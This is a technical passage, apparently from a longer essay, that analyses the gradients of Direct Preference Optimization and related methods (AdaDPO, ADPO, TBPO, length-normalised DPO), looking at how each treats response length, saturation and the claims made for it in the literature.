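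The same happens for the rejected response, with the opposite sign. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1, at the first training step with $\beta = 0.1$. The slopes are −50 and +0.5, a hundredfold difference in magnitude. Multiplying each slope by its response's probability gives −0.05 and +0.05.

For realistic lengths, such as a 400-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, with an average log-probability of −1 per token, the ratio is $e^{300}$, or about $10^{130}$. If this ratio determined the update, the short response would have no measurable effect on training.

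Liu and colleagues also plot the difference between the two log-probabilities against response length, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The difference follows length closely, but it would do so even in a model never trained on preference pairs, because a log-probability is a sum of negative terms, one per token. The plotted difference also leaves out the reference model's log-probabilities, which are subtracted in the margin.

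The other half of the argument, that pushing down long rejected responses has little effect on length, fits poorly with the paper's ablation. The proposed method, LD-DPO, reduces the influence of the tokens in the longer response past the length of the shorter one. The average AlpacaEval 2 answer fell from 393 tokens to 352 when LD-DPO was applied only to chosen responses, and to 351 when it was applied only to rejected responses.

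That second result seems odd, since it comes from weakening the terms that push long responses down, but saturation could explain it. The pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 400-token rejected one has a margin of 3 and a weight of 0.047 after a fall of 0.02 per chosen token and 0.08 per rejected token. Halving the contribution of the 300 extra tokens reduces the margin to 1.8 and raises the weight to 0.14, so even the extra tokens, at half strength, are pushed down harder than before. The ablation did not measure this, but saturation is a possible mechanism that accounts for the direction of the effect, unlike the probability ratio.

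### The same ratio, with the opposite conclusion

The ratio comes from a 2024 analysis by Duanyu Feng and colleagues. Other papers have used it to argue that the *rejected* response dominates, because training makes that response less probable and the slope with respect to its probability therefore becomes the steeper of the two. *SGDPO* (2025) makes this argument with each probability divided by its reference value, and concludes that DPO reduces bad answers quickly but improves good ones only slightly. *InfoPO* (2025) adds that the gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

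The chain rule excludes this too. The coefficient on a rejected token never exceeds $\beta$ in magnitude. Other things being equal, it also shrinks as the rejected response becomes less probable, because the margin grows. The fall in the chosen response's probability that *InfoPO* sets out to explain is real, but overlap between the two responses' gradients is enough to produce it.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the ratio and calls the DPO loss imbalanced towards the rejected response. However, neither the ratio nor the imbalance appears in its first theorem, which treats each whole response as an item with a single raw score and assumes that the gradients of these scores are similar in size and nearly unrelated. Under those assumptions, a DPO step on one pair raises the chosen response's score exactly as much as it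 lowers the rejected one's.

Equal changes in log-probability produce unequal changes in probability, and the more probable response changes more. If the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, a change of 0.1 in each log-probability adds about 0.0105 to the first and takes about 0.0019 from the second, so the chosen response's probability moves more than five times as far. The ratio of slopes suggests the reverse because a slope measures how much the loss changes per unit of probability, not how far the probability will move.

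### AdaDPO: equalising the two slopes

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, use those same two probabilities to illustrate the supposed imbalance: the slope for the rejected response is five times as steep. Their remedy gives the two log-ratios separate coefficients, $\beta_w$ and $\beta_l$, in place of the shared $\beta$:

$$\beta_l = \beta, \qquad \beta_w = \beta\cdot \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right)$$

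The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the gradient computation treat the fraction as a constant. This choice of $\beta_w$ equalises the slopes with respect to the two probabilities, each divided by its reference value. A simpler version, $\beta_w = \beta\cdot\mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l))$, equalises the slopes with respect to the probabilities themselves.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary DPO is already balanced in log-probabilities, and that AdaDPO deliberately unbalances it there. Write $k$ for $\beta_w/\beta$ and $m'$ for AdaDPO's margin. The gradient is then

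$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m')\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\Big] \;-\; (k-1)\,\beta\,\sigma(-m')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$$

The first part has the form of the DPO gradient. The second is ordinary supervised training on the chosen response, with a weight that depends on the pair. When the chosen response has gained probability relative to the rejected one, $k$ is above one and the gradient raises the probability of the chosen tokens more strongly than DPO does. It raises them less strongly than DPO when the model ranks the pair wrongly, because $k$ is then below one.

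The exact formula is hard to use on whole responses. A modest log-ratio gap of 25 gives $k = e^{25}$, about 70 billion, so the implementation caps $k$ at 2. The main experiments also compute it from averages per token:

$$k = \min\!\left(2,\; \exp\!\left[\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

If chosen tokens have risen by 0.05 on average and rejected ones have fallen by 0.05, $k$ is 1.11. Smaller values of $\beta$ let the model move further. At $\beta = 0.01$, a margin of 2 in ordinary DPO requires a log-ratio gap of 200. If two 300-token responses shift equally in opposite directions to produce that gap, $k$ would be about 1.95. So the tested method increases the coefficient on chosen tokens by between a few percent and a factor of two, far less than exact balance between whole-response probabilities would require.

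The experiments compared AdaDPO with DPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with four learning rates and four values of $\beta$, for 16 settings per method. On AlpacaEval 2, AdaDPO's best length-controlled win rate was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 settings, the higher raw win rate in 9, and shorter answers in 12. The settings share one model, one dataset and one judge, so they are weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments, but the advantage on this benchmark is fairly consistent.

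It did not clearly carry over to the other two benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, DPO won 42.9% of comparisons and AdaDPO 41.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals. MT-Bench scores were 8.01 for DPO and 8.03 for AdaDPO.

Chen and colleagues take the AlpacaEval results as direct evidence that the imbalance between slopes causes models to exploit length. The results give several reasons to doubt this:

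- DPO had not made the answers longer. In the best settings, average length on AlpacaEval 2 was 1,976 before preference training, 1,933 after DPO and 1,908 after AdaDPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO shortened answers from 589 to 525, and AdaDPO's were slightly longer, at 530.
- Allowing a closer approach to balance made the results worse. At $\beta = 0.01$, the length-controlled win rate was 44.2% with the cap at 2, 40.5% at 2.5, 38.4% at 5 and 34.9% at 10. Large coefficients may destabilise training for unrelated reasons, but a theory in which balance does the work would predict some benefit from a looser cap.
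- The two formulas for $\beta_w$ equalise different slopes and assign different coefficients, yet the paper reports essentially identical performance for both.

The extra supervised term is a simpler possible explanation. It works against likelihood displacement, as the paper suggests it might, and by the formula $m_A - m_B = \beta(L-S)(a+b)$ a smaller fall in log-probabilities would reduce the tilt towards pairs with long chosen responses. This explanation is also untested. A run with the same constant $k$ for every pair, say 1.2, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If it gave the same gains, the probability ratio would be unnecessary.

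### Overestimated rewards

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, which introduced the SamPO method, attributes length bias to the sum over tokens and does not use the probability ratio in its explanation. It argues that a chosen response much longer than the rejected one has more token log-ratios to sum, which leads to an "overestimated reward" and a larger contribution to the gradient. A short chosen response gets an underestimated reward and contributes less, however good it is. On this account, DPO learns from long, plausible answers at the expense of short, sound ones.

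The last step has the pair weight backwards. A larger margin reduces the weight, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also derives for a simplified model in which log-ratios are linear in a set of features. An overestimated reward would therefore mean a smaller gradient.

The paper's acknowledgements thank Shiyue Xu for correcting an error in Equation 5, the DPO gradient, in a previous draft. That equation has appeared with the margin itself, which the paper writes as $\Delta$, as the weight on the token gradients. The correct factor is $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$. The difference is easy to see at particular values:

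| Margin $\Delta$ | Weight if it were $\Delta$ | Correct weight at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | −2 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0018 |

If the margin were the weight, training could never start, because every margin begins at zero, and a wrongly ranked pair would be pushed further in the wrong direction. A larger margin would also bring a larger update, so the claim that overestimated rewards contribute more would follow. The correct factor doesn't support that claim, but the paper still uses it to explain verbosity.

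A longer chosen response also doesn't always have the larger reward. If log-probabilities have fallen on balance ($a+b$ below zero), a pair with a long chosen response and a short rejected one has a smaller margin, and so a larger weight, than its mirror image, in which the short response is chosen. The SamPO paper is then right that the long chosen response gets more gradient, but only because its reward is lower than that of the short chosen response in the mirror image.

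The remaining support for the argument is the number of token terms. A 400-token chosen response contributes four times as many token gradients as a 100-token one. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* describes this as long responses receiving "more gradient updates", which is accurate if that refers to token terms. But a 400-token rejected response also contributes four times as many terms, all of which push its token probabilities down, so the count alone does not favour length.

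*Limite 1B* claims, more carefully, that when two responses differ in length, the gap between their summed rewards partly reflects length rather than quality. This holds if training changes each token's log-ratio by a similar amount, which the DPO loss does not require. In the earlier example of judges who prefer one response 60% of the time, the best log-ratio gap is about 4.1 regardless of length. Two 100-token responses can reach it with changes of 0.02 per token, and two 400-token responses with changes of 0.005. The target contains no extra reward for length, so any that appears comes from how the model generalises and how far training has gone.

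### Does the plain sum penalise verbosity?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues the opposite, on the grounds that long responses have lower log-probabilities and that the model must assign high probability to every token of the chosen response.

The premise about log-probabilities is correct, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which is low for the same reason. In the guide's worked example, the chosen response has a log-probability of −15.3 under the trained model and −16.1 under the reference, while the rejected response has −12.8 and −12.5. The rejected response is more probable under both models, yet at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is +0.11 in favour of the chosen one.

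Even without a reference model, the lower log-probability of long responses would not make training favour short ones. Take responses of 400 and 100 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1 per token, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the long one is chosen, the margin starts at −30 and the pair weight is almost 1. If the short one is chosen, the margin starts at +30 and the weight is about $10^{-13}$. Short responses would start with higher scores, but nearly all of the gradient would come from pairs that train the model to favour long ones.

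The guide's other reason also fails. DPO requires only a gap between two log-ratios, and it can widen this gap while the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. The only part of the claim that holds is that long pairs saturate earlier, which does not specifically penalise long answers.

If the plain sum penalizes verbosity, the penalty was too weak to prevent long answers in the experiments of Park and colleagues. They trained models with the plain sum at $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The models' answers were longer on average than both the chosen and the rejected responses in the data, and longer still at smaller $\beta$. The chosen responses in those datasets were already slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the result does not isolate the effect of the loss.

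DPO does not normalise for length, but two features of its loss can also make it look as if it does. First, subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes the difference due to length that exists before training, so every pair starts at a margin of zero. Second, the log-sigmoid produces one loss value per pair, and the batch loss is the average over pairs, whereas supervised training that averages over all the tokens in a batch gives a 400-token answer four times the weight of a 100-token one.

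Length normalisation usually means dividing a response's summed score by its number of tokens. DPO leaves the sums undivided, so neither feature is length normalisation in this sense. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of models, compared plain DPO and length-normalised DPO as separate methods on UltraFeedback, and only the normalised version improved overall on the early checkpoint it started from.

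### What survives

The gradient supports a narrower version of several of these claims. Long responses contribute more token terms, whether they are chosen or rejected. Pairs of long responses tend to saturate sooner, which limits their influence but does not favour short responses. Liu and colleagues and the SamPO paper both conclude that pairs with long chosen responses can outweigh pairs with the lengths reversed. This can happen if log-probabilities have fallen on balance during training, a condition that is missing from both arguments and depends on the training run as well as the formula. The ratio of probabilities does not contribute to these effects, because it cancels before the update reaches the parameters.

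## Moving the sum over tokens outside the log-sigmoid

DPO applies the log-sigmoid once, to a pair's summed log-ratios, so many small changes can add up and remove most of a long pair's gradient. Oi and colleagues' Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) instead applies the log-sigmoid at every position and sums the results. It uses the same data and reference model as DPO, and its formula differs only in where the summation sign is placed.

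### Prefix rewards and a product of comparisons

A language model generates a response one token at a time, but the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO compares complete responses. Oi and colleagues consider this an inconsistency in DPO and propose ADPO to fix it.

ADPO assigns a reward $r^*(x, y_{\le i})$ to each prefix of a response, meaning the text up to and including position $i$. The prefix rewards add up to the reward of the whole response. At each position, a Bradley–Terry comparison sets the chosen response's prefix against the rejected one's, and the probability that the chosen response wins overall is the product of these comparisons:

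$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_{w,\le i}) - r^*(x, y_{l,\le i})\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons. As in DPO, $\beta$ times a log-ratio then replaces each reward, but this time it is the log-ratio of a single token. Write $\rho_{w,i}$ and $\rho_{l,i}$ for the log-ratios of the two tokens at position $i$, and $d_i$ for the margin at that position:

$$d_i = \beta\,(\rho_{w,i} - \rho_{l,i})$$

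The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so for a single pair the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i} d_i\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\sum_{i}\log\sigma(d_i)$$

### One weight per position

Differentiating the ADPO loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\,\beta\sum_{i}\sigma(-d_i)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x, y_{w,<i}) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x, y_{l,<i})\Big]$$

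The gradient differs from DPO's only in that each position $i$ has its own weight, $\sigma(-d_i)$, instead of sharing one weight across the pair. Before the first training step, all weights in both losses are 0.5, so the two gradients are identical for the same $\beta$. The placement of the sum matters only later, through how the weights saturate.

Suppose two responses have 400 tokens each, $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised every chosen token's log-probability by 0.05 and lowered every rejected token's by 0.05. Each position then has a margin of 0.01. DPO adds these up to a margin of 4, so its pair weight falls to 0.018. ADPO keeps them separate, so each position has a weight of 0.4975. A token's coefficient is therefore about 28 times as large under ADPO as under DPO. A position's weight under ADPO would fall to 0.018 only if the log-ratios of its two tokens differed by 40.

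With margins this small, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so ADPO weights the tokens in every pair about equally, whether or not the model already ranks the pair correctly. DPO's extra weight on badly ranked pairs largely disappears, and so does its implicit length regularisation. In the earlier example of a 400-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, the same drift reduced the sum of absolute token coefficients from 25 to 3.8 under DPO. Under ADPO the sum stays at 24.9, compared with 5.0 for a pair with 50 tokens on each side, so long pairs keep the influence that their token count gives them.

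At larger values of $\beta$, single tokens can saturate. Suppose $\beta = 1$, one rejected token has a log-ratio of −4, and the other tokens' log-ratios are 0. DPO's margin is then 4, so every other token in the pair also loses 96% of its initial weight. ADPO reduces the weight only at that one position. This difference matters because much of the change in DPO comes from a few tokens whose probability falls sharply, as Im and colleagues found. The difference may also explain the training curves of Oi and colleagues, in which chosen responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely, a pattern that was clearer when responses were divided more finely.

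### What the product leaves out

The probabilities of the two outcomes of a Bradley–Terry comparison add up to one, but this is not true of a product of several comparisons. With two positions and both margins at zero, the chosen and rejected responses each have a 0.25 probability of winning both comparisons. The remaining 0.5 is the probability of a split result, which no preference dataset records. With 400 positions, each response's probability of winning every comparison is about $10^{-120}$.

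The obvious repair is to rule out the split results and rescale what is left. Because $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = e^{d}$, this gives

$$\frac{\prod_i\sigma(d_i)}{\prod_i\sigma(d_i)+\prod_i\sigma(-d_i)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)$$

The right-hand side is DPO's preference probability. A properly normalised ADPO is therefore DPO again, and the difference between the two losses is the missing normalisation:

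$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \log\Big[\prod_i\sigma(d_i)+\prod_i\sigma(-d_i)\Big]$$

The bracket is the probability that all comparisons agree. It cannot exceed one, so the summed loss is an upper bound on DPO's. A low summed loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, but the bound is loose. At the first step, a pair with 400 positions has an ADPO loss of 277 and a DPO loss of 0.69. The extra term pushes the model to favor the chosen response at every position, whereas DPO requires only that the chosen response win in total.

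The two losses have different targets when judges disagree. If judges prefer one of two responses 60% of the time, DPO's best margin is 0.41 for the whole pair. ADPO applies the same 60–40 split at each position, so its best margin is 0.41 per position, or 162 over 400 positions. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is a log-ratio gap of about 1,600, which no real run would approach. In practice, the learning rate and number of steps would determine how far the model moves, and $\beta$ would do little to limit it. If the 60% reflected a preference for longer answers, ADPO would have a far more extreme target for that bias than DPO. If the labels came from a fair coin, the best margin would be zero under both losses, so ADPO does not favour long or short answers by itself.

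The derivation also has a gap in the step that replaces rewards with log-ratios. In DPO, the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses follow the same prompt. ADPO's normalising term depends on the prefix, and the prefixes differ once the two responses diverge. Oi and colleagues deal with this by treating two prefix rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the preceding text. But adding such a function changes the outcome of the comparison whenever the preceding texts differ, so rewards treated as equivalent can predict different preferences.

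The claim that ADPO preserves the optimal solution of the RLHF objective has a related problem. The proof adds up the prefix rewards and normalises once over whole responses, while the model in the derivation normalises at each step. If the entire reward falls on the last token, the step-by-step solution keeps the reference model's probabilities for all earlier tokens, although the true optimum favours openings that tend to lead to good endings. The two solutions agree only for some ways of dividing the reward among the prefixes.

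DPO probably did not need fixing, because the chain rule of probability lets any distribution over responses, including DPO's optimal model, be written as a product of next-token probabilities. ADPO may still be a useful training objective, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Token length and feedback length

Oi and colleagues distinguish two lengths. Token length is the number of tokens in a response. Feedback length is the number of separate comparisons into which the loss divides a response pair. It is one in DPO and can be as large as the token length in ADPO. Within each comparison, the loss sums the log-ratios inside the log-sigmoid. The name "feedback length" is a little misleading because each pair still has only one human or machine judgment, which the loss reuses more often as feedback length increases.

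The static family of ADPO losses splits both responses into windows of $k$ tokens, padding the shorter response with end-of-sequence tokens if their lengths differ. At $k=1$, a 400-token response and a 100-token one give 400 comparisons, and the last 300 compare a real token with padding. If the implementation masks the padding, the padding's log-ratio counts as zero, so the weight on each of those 300 tail tokens depends on that token alone. The loss then pushes the probability of each tail token up from its reference value if the longer response was chosen, and down if it was rejected.

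Without masking, the loss would train the model on hundreds of artificial end tokens, raising their probability when the short response was chosen and lowering it when that response was rejected. Text after the end of a response never appears in normal use, but this training could also affect where the model ends its responses.

The adaptive family instead divides every response into the same number of segments, $m$. With $m=4$, a 400-token response is split into segments of 100 tokens and a 100-token response into segments of 25, so the loss compares the first quarter of one with the first quarter of the other. No padding is needed if both responses have at least $m$ tokens. A response with fewer than $m$ tokens has some empty segments.

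If the change in log-ratios is spread evenly along the responses, each segment has a margin of $1/m$ times the DPO margin. The table applies this to the 400-token pair above and to the earlier example of likelihood displacement, in which chosen tokens fell by 0.02 and rejected tokens by 0.08. All rows use $\beta = 0.1$.

| Segments $m$ | Two 400-token responses, margin 4 | Displacement, 400-token response chosen over 100-token | Displacement, 100-token response chosen over 400-token |
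|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 16 or more segments, DPO no longer gives much extra weight to the pair with the long chosen response. Finer comparisons can therefore affect length in opposite ways. They remove the extra weight that displacement gives to long chosen responses, but they also remove the damping of long pairs, so any surplus of long winners in the data continues to influence the model.

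Judging by the table, lowering $\beta$ in DPO may also be a much simpler way to get most of the same effect. When the changes are evenly spread, ADPO with $m$ segments has $m$ times the gradient of DPO at $\beta/m$. The AdamW optimiser, which Oi and colleagues used for the mathematics runs, largely removes that constant factor by rescaling gradients. ADPO at $\beta=1$ and $m=256$ would then behave roughly like DPO at $\beta = 0.004$.

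Real changes are not spread evenly across a response. Oi and colleagues tracked the margins of a Llama model during ADPO training on mathematics. The margins were concentrated in the middle and later parts of the responses at first, then shifted towards the beginning, and ended up near the final answer. DPO with a very small $\beta$ is therefore not an exact substitute for ADPO, but it is the natural control experiment.

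### Accuracy and win rates

The main experiments trained four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tested them on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. ADPO used the adaptive family with 256 segments. It scored higher than DPO in all eight comparisons:

| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, ADPO | MATH500, DPO | MATH500, ADPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.4% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 21.0% |
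| Gemma-3-12B | 77.0% | 78.3% | 39.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.0% | 88.1% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 67.8% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 33.4% |

The standard deviations on GSM8K over three training runs were below 0.3 points, so the gains on that benchmark are larger than the variation between runs. On MATH500, the gains are 7 to 15 more problems solved out of 500, which is suggestive evidence for any one model and more convincing across all four.

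The mathematics runs used $\beta = 1$, and a separate comparison on GSM8K also tried 0.5 and 1.5. With each method at its best of the three values, ADPO still led by 0.8 to 4.2 points. But all three values are high for DPO. At $\beta = 1$, a log-ratio gap of 4 over a whole response saturates the pair, and the closest DPO equivalent of ADPO, at $\beta = 0.004$, is far below the range tested. The results therefore show that ADPO beats DPO at the same large $\beta$, but they don't show whether DPO with a much smaller $\beta$ would match ADPO.

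In their conversation experiments, Oi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by a small reward model. ADPO's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.8%, with 128 segments, compared with 40.3% for DPO (standard errors were about 0.8). With 256 segments, the number used in the main mathematics experiments, it scored 44.6%, about the same as the 44.7% of SimPO, which divides each response's log-probability by its length. The gain over DPO in raw win rate was smaller, 41.1% compared with 37.9% (standard errors were about 1.5). Since the gain was larger when the benchmark adjusted for length, longer answers are unlikely to explain it.

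The win rate also depended on how finely ADPO divided the responses. It was 41.0% with 2 segments, 44.1% with 16, and between 44.6% and 45.8% with 128 or more. The weights in the worked example follow a similar pattern, rising steeply up to 16 segments and then levelling off. This is consistent with the benefit coming from weaker saturation, but many other explanations would also predict an improvement that levels off. Token-by-token comparison in the static family also reached 45.8%, so padding did not visibly lower the win rate there.

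### Why ADPO's answers were longer

Oi and colleagues also report average output lengths for the mathematics models but don't state the unit. The methods compared include cDPO, a variant that keeps a single log-sigmoid but weights each rejected token by how much it seems to contribute to a wrong answer, and cADPO, which combines those weights with ADPO's separate comparisons.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | ADPO | cDPO | cADPO |
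|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 318 | 343 | 520 | 308 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH500 | 870 | 918 | 1,860 | 847 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | 391 | 519 | 334 | 287 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MATH500 | 895 | 2,192 | 1,175 | 841 |
| Qwen-3-8B, GSM8K | 300 | 295 | 300 | 314 |
| Qwen-3-8B, MATH500 | 514 | 526 | 527 | 510 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 258 | 281 | 262 | 250 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 683 | 663 | 697 | 630 |

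ADPO's answers were longer than DPO's in six of eight cases, and cADPO's were shorter than cDPO's in seven of eight. The large increases from DPO to ADPO were all in Gemma. In the other three models, the change in length was between −3% and +9%.

The paper's explanation is that comparing prefixes encourages a model to accumulate positive evidence step by step, so it spells out more of its reasoning. This does not follow from the loss. ADPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the model is not rewarded for writing more during training. Extra positions would not reduce the loss either, because each comparison adds a positive amount to it. The ADPO runs also used 256 segments for every pair, so longer responses did not have more comparisons.

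The explanation also predicts the wrong result for cADPO, which compares prefixes in the same way but produced shorter answers than cDPO. Oi and colleagues explain this result separately, arguing that under cDPO a model can dilute the penalties on critical tokens by adding more reasoning steps, and that local comparisons prevent this. But cDPO trains on fixed responses too, so a model cannot dilute the penalties this way.

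Weaker saturation could also explain ADPO's longer outputs. ADPO restrains the model less than DPO does at the same $\beta$, and Park and colleagues found that DPO with a smaller $\beta$ produced longer answers. But this explanation has the same problem, because cADPO's outputs should then have been longer than cDPO's. Two effects may both contribute, since finer comparisons remove both the damping of long pairs and the tilt from displacement, and either could dominate in a given run. Testing this would require the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in the training data and the average drift of each, neither of which the paper reports.

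Gemma's increase in answer length on MATH500 looks different from the rest. Its answers became 2.4 times as long while accuracy rose by 1.4 points. A few answers that fail to stop could produce this increase without any general change in how the model reasons. For example, the overall average would be the same if nine in ten answers had stayed at the old average length and the tenth had run to about 13,900. Such answers may also explain cDPO's length of 1,860 for Llama, which came with lower accuracy than plain DPO. Median lengths, or the share of answers that hit the length limit, would show whether this happened.

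### TokenRatio: correcting for different prefixes

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, also start from a Bradley–Terry comparison at each position, and their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), keeps the prefix term that ADPO drops. In one version, a token's score is the total reward to be expected if the model writes that token and the reference model then finishes the response. The margin at position $t$ becomes

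$$u_t = d_t + \beta\log\frac{Z(x, y_{w,<t})}{Z(x, y_{l,<t})}$$

where $Z$ is larger for prefixes that promise a higher reward. If the chosen response is already well ahead before position $t$, the margin is larger and the next token gets less of the credit. A small network attached to the language model estimates $\log Z$. A second version of TBPO replaces this term with one based on the KL divergence at each prefix.

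TBPO also replaces the log-sigmoid. With the default settings in the paper, its general formula reduces to this loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{-u_t}-u_t-1}{4}, \qquad T = \min\big(|y_w|, |y_l|\big)$$

The weight at each position is $(1+e^{-u_t})/4$, before division by $T$. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, as in DPO and ADPO, but never falls below 0.25, so no position saturates completely. If the chosen prefix is ahead by 2 in expected reward and the two tokens have equal log-ratios, the weight is 0.28.

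The choice of $T$ has a larger effect on length. The sum stops at the end of the shorter response, so the remaining tokens of the longer one, including its end-of-sequence token, get no gradient. Dividing by $T$ also gives every pair about the same total influence at the start of training, because the absolute token coefficients add up to $\beta$ regardless of the lengths.

In the earlier example, the 400-token response passed eight stopping points before its real end, and DPO's push on the end token's score was −1.2 when that response was chosen over a 100-token one. If the eight points are evenly spaced, only two fall within the first 100 tokens, and the push under TBPO is −0.4. With the labels reversed, the push is +1.2 under DPO and +0.4 under TBPO. Relative to the other tokens in the same positions, the length signal under TBPO is a third as strong as under DPO in either direction.

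Nguyen and colleagues report that TBPO produced shorter answers than DPO and several token-level methods, and also had the highest length-controlled win rates. They tested a Llama 3 8B model on 200 prompts each from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and a set of Reddit summaries, and the results held with two judges. The weaker length signal does not explain the shorter answers. The supervised model wrote the longest answers, so a method that taught less about length should have stayed closer to it than DPO did, but TBPO moved further away. Weights that do not saturate could have moved the model further in the same direction as DPO, towards shorter answers.

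Nguyen and colleagues suggest that better decisions early in a response lead to more concise answers. Both papers attribute a change in length to step-by-step comparison, but one uses it to explain longer answers and the other shorter ones. The experiments differ in data, tasks, weights and the treatment of tails, so the results do not contradict each other. But they make it hard to believe that step-by-step comparison has a fixed effect on length.

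In an ablation on six tests of general ability, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.2 after DPO, 68.4 after TBPO without the prefix correction, and 70.4 or 70.5 with it, depending on the version. About half of the improvement over DPO therefore remained without the correction. The ablation did not measure output length.

Both methods apply one preference label at many token positions, so a wrong label could do more harm. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of training pairs, the average score of both TBPO versions fell by 2.9 points, to 67.5 and 67.6, which is still above DPO's score with clean labels. They did not train DPO on the noisy data, so it remains unknown whether comparing at every position makes training more sensitive to wrong labels.

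## Dividing by response length

Length-normalised DPO keeps ordinary DPO's single log-sigmoid per pair but divides each response's log-ratio by the response's number of tokens, so a score no longer grows just because it sums more terms. Tülu 3 uses this loss. SimPO, a related method, applies the same division without a reference model.

### Length-normalised DPO

The margin becomes a difference between two averages:

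$$m = \beta\left[\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

Differentiating the loss as before gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right]$$

A token's coefficient is therefore $+\beta\sigma(-m)/|y_w|$ in the chosen response and $-\beta\sigma(-m)/|y_l|$ in the rejected one. At the first training step every margin is zero, so the coefficient has magnitude $\beta/(2|y|)$. The absolute coefficients in a response then add up to $\beta/2$ whatever its length, but the coefficient on each token is four times as large in a 100-token response as in a 400-token one.

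Dividing by length also changes the pair weight. If the log-probabilities of chosen tokens have changed by $a$ on average and those of rejected tokens by $b$, the margin is $\beta(a-b)$, which doesn't depend on length. Under DPO, falls of 0.02 per chosen token and 0.08 per rejected token gave pair A (400 tokens chosen over 100) ten times the weight of pair B (100 chosen over 400), an example of the imbalance that likelihood displacement can cause. With averaging, the two pairs have equal weights. Long pairs also no longer saturate sooner than short ones. ADPO with many segments likewise removes both effects.

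When a few tokens account for most of the change in log-probability, as Im and colleagues found, averaging can overcorrect. Suppose every chosen response has a log-ratio of +5 and every rejected one −5, regardless of length. At $\beta = 5$, the margin is 0.5 for two 100-token responses and 0.05 for two 1,000-token responses. Long pairs then saturate later than short ones, the reverse of what happens in DPO when changes are spread evenly across tokens.

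Training on the labels can still make a model write more. In the earlier example, a 400-token answer had eight plausible stopping points before its end, and a 100-token answer had two. Under DPO, the contributions from the two real endings cancelled, and the long answer's extra stopping points lowered the end token's score. Both answers have one stopping point per 50 tokens, so dividing by length makes the stopping points' contributions cancel and leaves those from the endings. The long answer's ending contributes +0.4/400 = +0.001, and the short answer's contributes −0.4/100 = −0.004. Pair A therefore still makes the model less likely to stop, and pair B makes it more likely to.

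### Converting β between the two losses

If both responses in a pair have $n$ tokens, length-normalised DPO at a given $\beta$ is exactly ordinary DPO at $\beta/n$. The table compares length-normalised DPO at $\beta = 5$ with ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. Its last two columns give the difference in average log-ratio per token at which the margin reaches 2, so that the pair weight falls to 0.12.

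| Tokens in each response | DPO $\beta$ equivalent to a normalised 5 | Gap per token for a margin of 2, DPO at 0.1 | Gap per token for a margin of 2, normalised at 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
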